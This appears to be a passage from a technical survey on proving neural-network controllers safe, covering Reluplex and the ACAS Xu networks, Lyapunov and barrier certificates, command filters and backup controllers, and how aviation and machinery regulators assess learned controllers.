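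Gaba and colleagues' 2026 review of general robot models still lists safety, explainability, real-time computing and the transfer from simulation among the main limitations. Larger models have therefore brought back the problem of real-time computing, which ANYmal's network had solved by running in 25 microseconds.

Most of the progress depends on having a good simulator. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues gave a data centre's cooling plant as an example of a system too complex to model properly, and many industrial plants are like it. In such plants, the policy has to learn from operating records or from the plant itself, and the records seldom include what happens when safety limits are broken, because operators took care not to break them. DeepMind's cooling controllers worked under these conditions, but only within limits the operators had set and with conventional control ready to take over.

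## Proving a learned controller safe, and limiting it while it runs

A deep policy can pass thousands of tests and still fail in a state nobody tested. Besides testing, engineers can prove properties of the network alone, prove properties of the network and plant together, or have another program limit the network's commands while the machine runs.

| What the engineer assures | Typical statement | What remains open |
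|---|---|---|
| The network alone | For every input in this range, the output stays in that range | Whether those outputs keep the plant safe |
| The closed loop | From every start in this region, the plant settles or avoids the unsafe states | Whether the real plant matches the model |
| A limit during operation | Another program replaces any command that would break the limit | Whether the replacement is safe and comes in time |

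The hand-derived proofs of the 1990s also covered the closed loop, but each applied to a whole class of networks and plants. In newer methods, a computer searches for a proof about one trained network with fixed weights.

### Checking a network on its own

Most modern networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, so each unit is either on or off. If we knew which units were on, the network would reduce to one linear formula, and its largest output over a range of inputs would be easy to find.

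Suppose a network has two ReLU units and its output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). To prove that the output never exceeds 1 for inputs between −1 and 1, we look for an input that breaks the claim. If only the first unit is on, the output is x, and if only the second is on, it is −x. Neither can exceed 1 in this range, and at x = 0 the output is 0, so the claim is true. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

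*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to avoid checking most of the combinations of on and off units. The program starts from a guess that breaks some of the network's equations and repairs them one at a time. Suppose we want to know whether an input between 0 and 1 can make the two-unit network output at least 0.5. The program sets everything to zero and raises the output to 0.5. It then raises the first unit's output to match, then that unit's input, and then the network's input. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, so its output stays at zero and all the equations hold. The program has found that x = 0.5 works without trying the on and off cases separately. It splits a unit into those two cases only after repairing it five times. In practice, it often needed to split only about a tenth of the units.

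### ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified avionics hardware. Its developers had trained 45 networks, totaling under 3 megabytes, to replace the table. Each network had 300 ReLUs and took five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scored five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

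Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Simulation can't rule out a bad output between the tested points, whereas Reluplex checks every point in a range.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores well when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
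| The advice is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| The advice is consistent within a particular region (four versions) | 1 each | Proved for all |
| The advice is never a strong turn when the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer |
| After "weak left", with large vertical separation, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |

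The last refutation was a real fault. Reluplex produced an input for which the network disagreed with the original table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulation, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The other 35 refutations were harmless. They arose because the networks tended strongly to repeat their previous advice. The engineers decided this was acceptable, so the property being checked was wrong in those cases.

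The 41 proofs in the first row took about four and a half days of computing in total, and one of the single-network proofs took 50 hours. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Still, Reluplex was much faster than general-purpose solvers. It solved each of eight simple problems in at most 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved only three of them within four hours each.

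Reluplex used ordinary rounded arithmetic and checked the accumulated error, but did not guarantee that rounding never changed an answer. More importantly, proving these properties does not prove that the aircraft will miss each other. A network can give the specified advice at every moment while the sequence of turns still leads to a collision. Katz and colleagues left the question of whether the aircraft would collide to later work that would include their motion.

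### Lyapunov and barrier conditions

Write g(x) for the state that follows x when the learned controller is running. For a Lyapunov function V, the main condition to check is

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x)

for every x in some region that the plant never leaves, where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

Often it is enough to show that the plant avoids certain states. A barrier certificate is a function B with three properties:

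- B(x) ≤ 0 for every permitted starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- B(g(x)) ≤ λB(x) for every other state, where λ is a fixed number from 0 to 1.

B starts at or below zero, and the third condition keeps it there, so the plant never reaches an unsafe state.

The unstable plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), with inputs limited to 1 in size, makes a convenient test. Let the controller be the small network

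u = 1 − ReLU(0.5x + 1) + ReLU(0.5x − 1),

which is simply feedback with a gain of 0.5 that stops at the actuator's limit. Suppose the plant starts within 3 of the reference and a deviation of 5 is unsafe. Then B(x) = |x| − 4 works. It is at most −1 at the start and at least 1 in the unsafe states. The size of the next deviation is 0.7|x| up to |x| = 2 and 1.2|x| − 1 beyond, so B never rises while |x| is below 5. The third condition therefore holds with λ = 1.

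### Bounding a network over a whole range

That check was easy because the network had two units and the plant had one state. For larger networks, verifiers calculate guaranteed bounds on the condition over a box of states at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier does this.

For the example, let us prove that every state from 1 to 4 moves towards zero. The next state is positive throughout this range, so it is enough to show that x − g(x) is positive. Written out, this is

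F(x) = −0.2x − 1 + ReLU(0.5x + 1) − ReLU(0.5x − 1).

A crude method takes the worst value of each term separately: −0.8, −1, 1.5 and −1. These add up to −1.3, which proves nothing. The bound is poor because it combines one term's value at x = 4 with another's at x = 1.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of x. The first unit is on throughout the range, so it equals 0.5x + 1 exactly. The second switches on at x = 2, but its output never rises above the straight line x/3 − 1/3, which joins its values at the two ends of the range. Putting these into F gives

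F(x) ≥ 1/3 − x/30,

which is at least 0.2 everywhere between 1 and 4. One short calculation has covered infinitely many states.

If the bound is still inconclusive, the program cuts the box into smaller ones and tries again, because straight lines fit a curve better over a shorter range. This is called branch and bound, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Even the crude method succeeds here if we cut the range into five suitable pieces. F approaches zero near the operating point, so verifiers usually allow a small tolerance or leave out a tiny region around it.

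### Learning the controller and its proof together

An engineer can train one network as the controller and a second as V or B, penalising both wherever a condition fails. Training at sample points isn't enough, because a condition can still fail at other points. One example is the loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 0.01 sin(200x(k)), which came from the estimate with the wrong slope in the section on stability proofs. V = x² falls when tested at x = 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on, but at x = 0.001 the next state is about −0.0015, so V rises.

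The usual remedy is to train both networks, search for a state that violates a condition, add that state to the training data, and repeat. When the search finds no more violations, a verifier tries to prove that none exist. If the verifier finds a violation, training resumes.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, used a fast gradient-based search during training and ran the slow verifier only at the end. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a box, then certified only the largest region V(x) < c that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues instead chose a level ρ and had the verifier prove that, for every x in the box with V(x) < ρ, V falls by the required fraction and the next state stays in the box. Those values of x make up the certified region.

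In the paper's two-dimensional example, each step shrinks the state by a tenth, V is the squared distance from the centre, and the box runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. The old method certifies a circle of area 3.14, while the new one certifies the whole square, of area 4. The difference grows quickly with dimension. In ten dimensions, the ball would fill only about 0.25% of the box.

Li and colleagues write that the counterexample loop often needs a specially prepared starting point and may produce networks that are hard to verify, even if they are correct. They recommend including the verifier's bounds in the training penalty. On a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, this produced a controller that took a fifth as long to verify. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines the penalty so that reaching zero is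 itself a proof.

A certificate can come from any source if the check is sound, because a bad proposal then wastes time but can't produce a false proof. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose Lyapunov and barrier functions. The proof language Lean and an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold) then check them.

### How large a system can be verified

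Cutting each axis of a box of states into ten pieces gives 100 smaller boxes for a plant with two states, a million for one with six (such as a drone moving in a vertical plane) and a trillion for one with twelve (such as a drone flying freely). Good bounds greatly reduce these numbers but don't change the trend. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) presents a much faster verifier, tested on six simulated systems, but still warns that verification can become intractable as the number of states grows.

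The largest figures for 2026 therefore need some care:

| Work | Largest system | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural certificates with SMT solvers, as tested in *SCORE* | 2 states | Proof |
| *SCORE*'s own method | 500 states, linear | Statistical evidence |
| Alavi and colleagues, traffic network | 1,000 states, monotone | Proof |
| Alavi and colleagues, oscillator network | 13,659 states, monotone | Proof |

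*SCORE* (2026) handles systems with up to 500 states by searching for violations and estimating statistically how bad any it missed could be. Its large test system was linear, so engineers could have found a Lyapunov function for it by standard methods, and the test shows only that the search scales well.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, get real proofs for thousands of states by restricting the kind of plant. A system is monotone if raising any state or input never lowers any later state:

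if x ≤ y and u ≤ v, then f(x, u) ≤ f(y, v),

where f gives the next state. In a monotone traffic model, more cars now never mean fewer cars later. If the roads stay below their limits with the most cars on every road and the heaviest inflow, they also stay below them with fewer. One corner of a box then stands for the whole box, although a box with 1,000 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners. Under some conditions on how the box is divided, the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the number of states.

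Few robots are monotone. Even a pendulum isn't, because the further it swings to the right, the harder gravity pulls it back to the left, so a larger angle now means a lower speed later. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But the larger system usually tracks a range of possible states, and that range can grow so wide that the proof fails even though the plant is safe. For general nonlinear plants under a neural controller, proofs still mostly cover systems with only a few state variables, far fewer than ANYmal's walking policy or the tokamak controllers involve.

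### Models and cameras

Computer-checked proofs, like hand-derived ones, hold only for the plant model. In the barrier example, the proof guarantees that a plant starting at 3 never reaches 5. If the real actuator responds three steps late, the deviation grows from 3 to 3.6, 4.32 and then 5.18, so the plant enters the unsafe region before the first correction arrives. Li and colleagues show how to include disturbances of bounded size, and an engineer can add a known delay to the state. Both additions make the verifier's problem larger, and the proof still doesn't cover effects that nobody has thought of.

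Camera images make it hard to specify which situations a proof should cover. An engineer can write "directly ahead" as a range of angles for the ACAS Xu networks, whose inputs have clear meanings, but nobody can write "a gate is ahead" as a range of pixel values. Yang and colleagues certified controllers that don't measure the whole state, including one for a pendulum that measures only the angle. A second network estimates the rest, and the proof has to cover the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. The proof also requires a formula for the measurement in terms of the state. That formula is trivial for a pendulum's angle, but for a camera it would have to describe how the scene looks from every position and in every light.

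A verifier can prove that slightly changing every pixel does not change the output. Katz and colleagues proved something similar for the five ACAS Xu inputs: at one test point, changes of up to 0.025 in each input could not alter the advice, but changes of 0.05 could. However, a small camera movement can change many pixels by a large amount, which such a proof does not cover. The practical alternative is to assume a limit on the error in the vision system's position estimate and certify the controller for any error within that limit. The limit is based on testing, and the Delft racing drone's occasional large vision errors are the kind that would exceed it.

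### Filtering commands

Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018), in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, thought it unrealistic to verify every part of an autonomous machine. They considered this far harder than proving that a chip with billions of transistors does everything it should, so they expected more from monitors that watch the machine as it runs.

A barrier-function filter is one such monitor. It uses a function h that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. For a plant whose state changes at the rate f(x) + G(x)u, h is a control barrier function if at every safe state some permitted input u satisfies

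∇h(x) · [f(x) + G(x)u] ≥ −αh(x),

where α is a positive constant. The plant may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. At each moment, the filter sends the permitted input closest to the one the policy chose.

In discrete time, the condition becomes h(next) ≥ (1 − α)h(now). For the same unstable plant with a limit at 4, h = 4 − x, and setting α = 0.5 gives u ≤ 2 − 0.7x. At x = 1, this allows the actuator's full range. At x = 3, the input can be at most −0.1, so if the policy outputs 0.5, the filter sends −0.1 instead and the state moves to 3.5, halfway to the limit.

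If the policy keeps pushing, the plant creeps towards 4 and stays near it, which is safe but isn't good control. The filter also works only if the actuator can keep the plant within the limit. With the limit at 6, holding the plant at the edge would take an input of −1.2, and the actuator can supply only −1. Engineers therefore have to check the control barrier condition in advance over the whole safe region, which again gets harder as the dimension grows. Researchers in reinforcement learning use "shield" more generally, for any component that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one.

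### Switching to a backup

The Simplex architecture keeps a complete backup controller ready. The learned controller runs the plant until a monitor finds that the state is about to leave the region from which the backup can recover it, and then the backup takes over. The floating limiter on NASA's F-15 triggered this kind of switch.

When to switch depends on how quickly the backup acts. In the example, no controller can bring the plant back from beyond 5. Suppose the learned controller may do its worst, pushing outwards with an input of 1, until the backup takes over:

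| Steps before the backup acts | The monitor must call it before x reaches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 0.79 |

With a three-step delay, the learned controller can work in only a small part of the recoverable region. Xiang and colleagues describe a method by Stanley Bak and others that lets it use more of that region. The method's monitor calculates within tens of milliseconds where the plant could go next, so it can take control away from the learned controller later than a boundary fixed in advance would allow.

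The backup controller must also be able to keep the system safe from whatever state it is in when the backup takes over. A data centre can return to its old cooling rules at any time, but a robot in the middle of a jump can't stop, and a backup that could land it safely might be almost as complicated as the policy it replaces.

Some recent backup controllers are also learned. Chen (2026), in *AEGIS*, trained a small network to predict from a robot policy's internal signals whether the current attempt at a task would fail. When the risk was high, a larger and stronger policy took over. In simulated tests, the weaker policy alone failed 646 of 700 attempts. The switch rescued 10.1% of those failures, about twice the 5.1% rescued by switching equally often at random moments. Nobody had proved anything about the stronger policy. Chen also cites a case with language models in which a very accurate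 failure predictor lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points, because its interventions disrupted attempts that were going well.

A learned controller may need a backup even if its policy is sound, because measurements can arrive late. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking*, consider a self-driving car whose observations usually arrive promptly but are occasionally very late. A switch between the learned policy and a rule-based controller starts a clock at each cycle. If an observation arrives before time t, the learned policy acts on it. Otherwise the rule-based controller takes over and returns control only when conditions such as the state of the road allow.

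A threshold t that is too short makes too little use of the better driver, while one that is too long risks a collision. Su and colleagues model the switch using the probability of each delay, and a program then calculates the settings that perform best while meeting the safety requirements. The program can also vary t during the drive or choose it at random from a calculated distribution. However, the result depends on the delay probabilities in the model, and rare long delays are the hardest to measure. The method also assumes that a trustworthy backup already exists.

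### The X-62A flights

The best-known full-size aircraft to use these ideas is the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. Learned controllers first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023, one of them flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. DARPA reported that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, nose to nose, at 1,200 miles an hour.

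Nobody had proved the policies safe, so safety depended on the aircraft and its crew. The aircraft had been built to carry experimental control laws, and its computers automatically hand control back to the crew if a flight exceeds set limits. Safety pilots on board could also switch the learned controller off, though according to DARPA they never had to during the dogfights.

The programme made 21 flights in about ten months and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The team could hardly have kept up that pace if every new policy had needed its own proof, which is probably the strongest practical argument for run-time limits. But 21 flights provide little evidence about rare failures. The final safeguard was also a trained pilot with altitude to spare, and an uncrewed aircraft would not have that safeguard.

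### Repairing a certificate after deployment

A certificate that was correct at installation may no longer prove the controller safe after someone parks a lorry in the robot's path. A shield can steer the robot around the lorry, but it has to intervene again on every trip. Lv, Wang and colleagues instead repair the barrier certificate once, in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (November 2026).

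The method draws a box around the obstacle, typically about twice its size, and leaves the policy and certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, it first recalculates only the last layer of the certificate network. The barrier conditions are linear in that layer's weights, so a standard optimisation program can find the new weights quickly. The program checks the conditions on a grid, with enough margin to cover the points in between. If no solution exists, the method adjusts the policy too, and as a last resort it retrains both networks within the box. Finally, it checks that the old and new certificates fit together wherever the plant can cross the edge of the box.

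Lv and colleagues tried this on four simulated benchmarks with five new obstacles each, and it succeeded every time:

| Benchmark | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, third obstacle | Full retraining, first obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 s | 14 s | 1,516 s |
| B2 | 50 s | 11 s | 1,310 s |
| Mountain car | 322 s | 29 s | 1,114 s |
| Pendulum | 932 s | 86 s | Failed within two hours |

The reported speed-up where retraining succeeded averaged 17 times across only three cases, with individual speed-ups of about 22, 26 and 3.5 times. Average reward fell by 16% after five obstacles.

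In 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, a shield intervened 1,354 times and kept the plant safe in 97% of runs, compared with 100% for the repaired controller. The shield used 573 seconds of computing and the repairs used 96, so on these figures repair takes less computing than shielding after about 33 runs. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the shield is the better choice for an obstacle that will soon be gone.

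The benchmarks are small, and the grid would grow quickly with more state variables. The repair relies on the perception system to report the obstacle's position correctly. The first repair on the pendulum took more than 15 minutes, so a real machine would have to stop or rely on a shield until the new certificate was ready.

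## What regulators ask of a learned controller

Before a learned controller can enter service on a civil aircraft, a certification authority such as the FAA or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must judge whether the evidence for it is good enough. For industrial machinery, the manufacturer usually makes that judgement, though European law requires an independent assessor for some products. In late 2026 the aviation authorities were still drafting their requirements for machine learning. They accepted frozen networks in less critical roles, treated online learning as a research topic, and were only beginning to deal with reinforcement learning.

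### Why ordinary software assurance fits badly

Engineers certify most aircraft software under the DO-178C standard. They write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and check that their tests run all the code. Suppose a pump's software must remove a speed correction whenever the water pressure falls below 4.2 bar. One line of code does this, and tests at 4.1 and 4.3 bar cover both outcomes. An inspector can trace the requirement to that line and then to its tests.

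A neural network's code is the same simple arithmetic whatever the network is for. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which come from the training data. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can run 100% of this code. If someone reversed the sign of an important weight, the same test would still give 100% coverage, but the network might slow a pump that it should speed up.

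The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, explains that tracing to requirements also fails, because a designer can't derive thousands of weights from a higher-level requirement or say what each one contributes to it. Engineers train networks on powerful computers and then convert them to run on smaller ones on the aircraft. The conversion can change the outputs slightly, so tests of the original network are not enough.

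### What the aviation authorities cover

The evidence an authority expects depends on how much harm a failure could do. Aviation engineers use five design assurance levels: A for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for those with no effect on safety. An airliner's main flight controls are at level A.

The table compares EASA's guidance, including a March 2024 concept paper and later proposals, with the FAA's roadmap and a draft industry standard. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the draft together, and their committee outlined it in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

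| | EASA guidance | FAA roadmap | Draft ARP6983/ED-324 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen networks | Levels C and D at first | Least critical uses first | Up to level C |
| Online learning | Not accepted yet | Left to research | Excluded |
| Reinforcement learning | Deferred in 2024, added in a 2026 proposal | No separate treatment, but a frozen policy counts as "learned" | Left to a second edition |

### EASA

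In April 2022, EASA issued its first special condition on machine learning, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*. Special conditions are extra requirements for designs that the existing rules don't cover. EASA's 2024 concept paper is more detailed but not yet binding. It mainly covers supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer.

Developers must document their data from collection to the finished network, and show that the data are accurate, complete and representative of the conditions in which the network will operate. They must declare the range of those conditions and test the network on separate data. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA wants a numerical bound on how much worse the network could do on new inputs, as well as tests with small disturbances and in abnormal conditions. The system must also record data for safety monitoring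 and accident investigation.

In conventional avionics, a designer can sometimes justify a lower assurance level for one part because an independent part would catch its failure. EASA does not yet allow this reduction for parts inside a machine-learning component.

EASA is preparing binding rules and proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications are limited to systems that assist people or work with them. They cover supervised learning and learning from unlabelled data, with reinforcement learning to be added later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

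In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The consultation closed in August. In September, EASA suggested in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators that developers be asked how, after installation, they will detect falling performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour (EASA, 2026).

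### The FAA

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It can assess a learned system before use and then monitor it in service like other equipment. A manufacturer may retrain the network on operating data, but each new version needs its own assurance. A learning system has no final version to assess, so the evidence would have to cover the learning process. In 2024 the FAA expected work on assuring learning systems to remain at an early research stage for more than three years. It thought international methods for assuring highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

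Meanwhile, the FAA agrees the evidence for each project with the company concerned. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it has told industry that it expects requirements based on six characteristics of the trained network:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating range
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
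- how much its output changes when an input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The FAA's approach may allow learned control of small drones. Its roadmap suggests that level D may be appropriate on these aircraft even for systems that could lead to a loss of control.

### The joint standard

The joint standard would give both authorities a common method. Developers would set requirements for the network, manage the data, train and verify the network, and check that it still performs as well on the aircraft's computer. They can't use the standard if the hazard analysis puts the function above level C. The committee's 2025 outline deals with development and installation much more than with monitoring in service.

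SAE's first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried about delays, while the FAA thought the draft put too much emphasis on the development process and too little on testing the finished network.

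### Machinery and European law

Functional safety is protection that depends on a control system working correctly, such as a switch that stops a press when someone opens its guard. In January 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in such systems. It offers guidance but sets no requirements.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. The report also distinguishes networks that make safety decisions from those outside the safety function. A network outside the safety function can still affect safety indirectly, for example by making the safety system act more often. The protections the report describes include a conventional monitor that keeps the network within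 limits. A successor series, TS 22440, is meant to turn the guidance into requirements.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from January 2027. It requires an independent assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". That wording clearly covers online learning, but it is less clear whether it covers a network that finished learning at the factory. The regulation doesn't ban online learning, but it forbids changes, including those made during learning, that could lead to a hazardous situation.

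The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that needs an independent assessment. The developer of a high-risk system must manage risks, use suitable data, keep automatic logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these obligations. The Act applies to aircraft through aviation law, and EASA's proposed specifications are part of that process.

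### One case: a network that trims a pump

In a hypothetical plant, a pump supplies cooling water to a machine at 5 bar. The machine overheats if the pressure stays below 4 bar. A conventional controller can run the pump safely but wastes energy. A neural network, trained on two years of plant records and then frozen, reads the pressure, flow and temperature and adjusts the pump's speed by up to 5% either way. If the pressure falls below 4.2 bar, a monitor removes the adjustment and the conventional controller runs the pump alone.

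| Subject | Easy to show | Hard to show |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where every record came from and who checked it | Behaviour with blocked filters or failing sensors, which operators tried to avoid |
| Operating range | Limits on each of the three inputs | Safe behaviour in unusual combinations within those limits |
| Robustness | A small change in an input barely changes the adjustment | The whole loop is stable on the real pipework |
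| Monitoring | Logs of pressure, adjustments and takeovers | Early warning that the plant has changed |
| Backup | The takeover works for each fault the engineers simulate | The network and monitor won't fail together |

Some of the easy evidence is quite strong. A pump's pressure varies roughly with the square of its speed, so a constant 5% reduction in speed lowers 5 bar to about 4.5, which is harmless. But if wear has lowered the normal pressure to 4.4 bar, the same reduction takes it just below 4, and the monitor has to act in time. Even with a limit on the network's output, an adjustment that swings in step with a natural oscillation in the pipes could also do more harm than a constant one.

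The numerical bound that EASA wants is hard to establish even with a large dataset. If a network passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Two years of readings, one per second, make 63 million records, but neighbouring records are almost identical. If only whole days count as independent, we can conclude from 730 days without a failure only that failures occur on fewer than about 0.4% of days, at the same confidence level. Even this bound holds only if future days resemble the recorded ones, and they may not, because the old controller was running when the data was recorded and the network will change the conditions it meets.

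The backup greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose dangerous failures must occur less than once in a million hours. The network and monitor together meet this target if the network goes wrong less than once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses fewer than one fault in 1,000. About four months of running and 3,000 simulated faults, all without a failure, would support those two figures. Showing that the network alone meets the target, with the same confidence, would take about three million hours without a failure, or 340 years on one pump. The combined result assumes that the network and monitor fail independently. A pressure sensor stuck at 5 bar could mislead both, so the monitor needs its own sensor.

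In its roadmap, the FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safety isn't the main controller. For the pump, the reason is that the network saves energy. Under TR 5469, the engineer could try to keep the network outside the safety function and focus the evidence on the monitor and backup, which are conventional software. The same design would count for less in aviation, because EASA would not yet accept the network's component if it were assigned level B, however good the backup was.

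### What has been approved

Collins Aerospace obtained the FAA's agreement on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. It is a level D function, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the network still had to meet all the normal requirements.

The closest example in a safety-critical role is ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. The FAA says its risk models were "developed through machine learning". Computers worked out its advice in advance and stored it in tables, so it doesn't learn in flight. It advises pilots to climb or descend but isn't a flight controller. The neural networks that Katz and colleagues checked were a prototype replacement for the drone version's tables.

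Neither the FAA's roadmap nor Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a neural network approved to move an aircraft's controls. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists uses such as spotting runway obstacles, inspecting aircraft and managing traffic, but no low-level control loop. The self-adjusting controllers on Boeing's guided bombs and NASA's Space Launch System entered service, but outside civil certification, and neither is known to use a neural network.

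### Too strict or too lenient?

Some people in the industry think regulators should judge a controller by what it does. Ford, quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, says engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice". The treatment of reinforcement learning supports this view. Suppose an engineer freezes a policy trained by reinforcement learning and trains a second network to copy it. The copy fits the 2024 guidance better because it was trained by supervised learning, even if the two networks control the plant identically.

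There is a reason to treat reinforcement learning differently from supervised learning. An assessor can check the right answers in a supervised data set, but in reinforcement learning only the reward defines what is right, and the trained controller inherits any mistake in the reward. Researchers have begun to work out what evidence would help. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for building safety arguments and applies it to a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding.

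The case for allowing online learning is weaker, because nobody has yet shown how to certify a controller whose stability margins keep changing. But excluding online learning rules out controllers that could adapt to unforeseen damage, as NASA's F-15 was meant to.

The opposite complaint is that the rules accept weak evidence. The FAA's objection to the draft standard supports this complaint, because a well-documented development process doesn't prove that the finished network works. The guidance also has gaps. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, says that EASA relies on a defined operating range but doesn't tell developers how to define one. The paper proposes a method for doing so.

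For controllers, the most serious weakness is that good records and a low average error don't show that the closed loop is stable. The section on stability proofs gave the example of an estimate with the wrong slope. Measuring how the output responds to small input changes, as the FAA requires, would probably have exposed that fault if the engineer had tested close enough to zero, but someone would still have to work out how the measured slope affects the plant.
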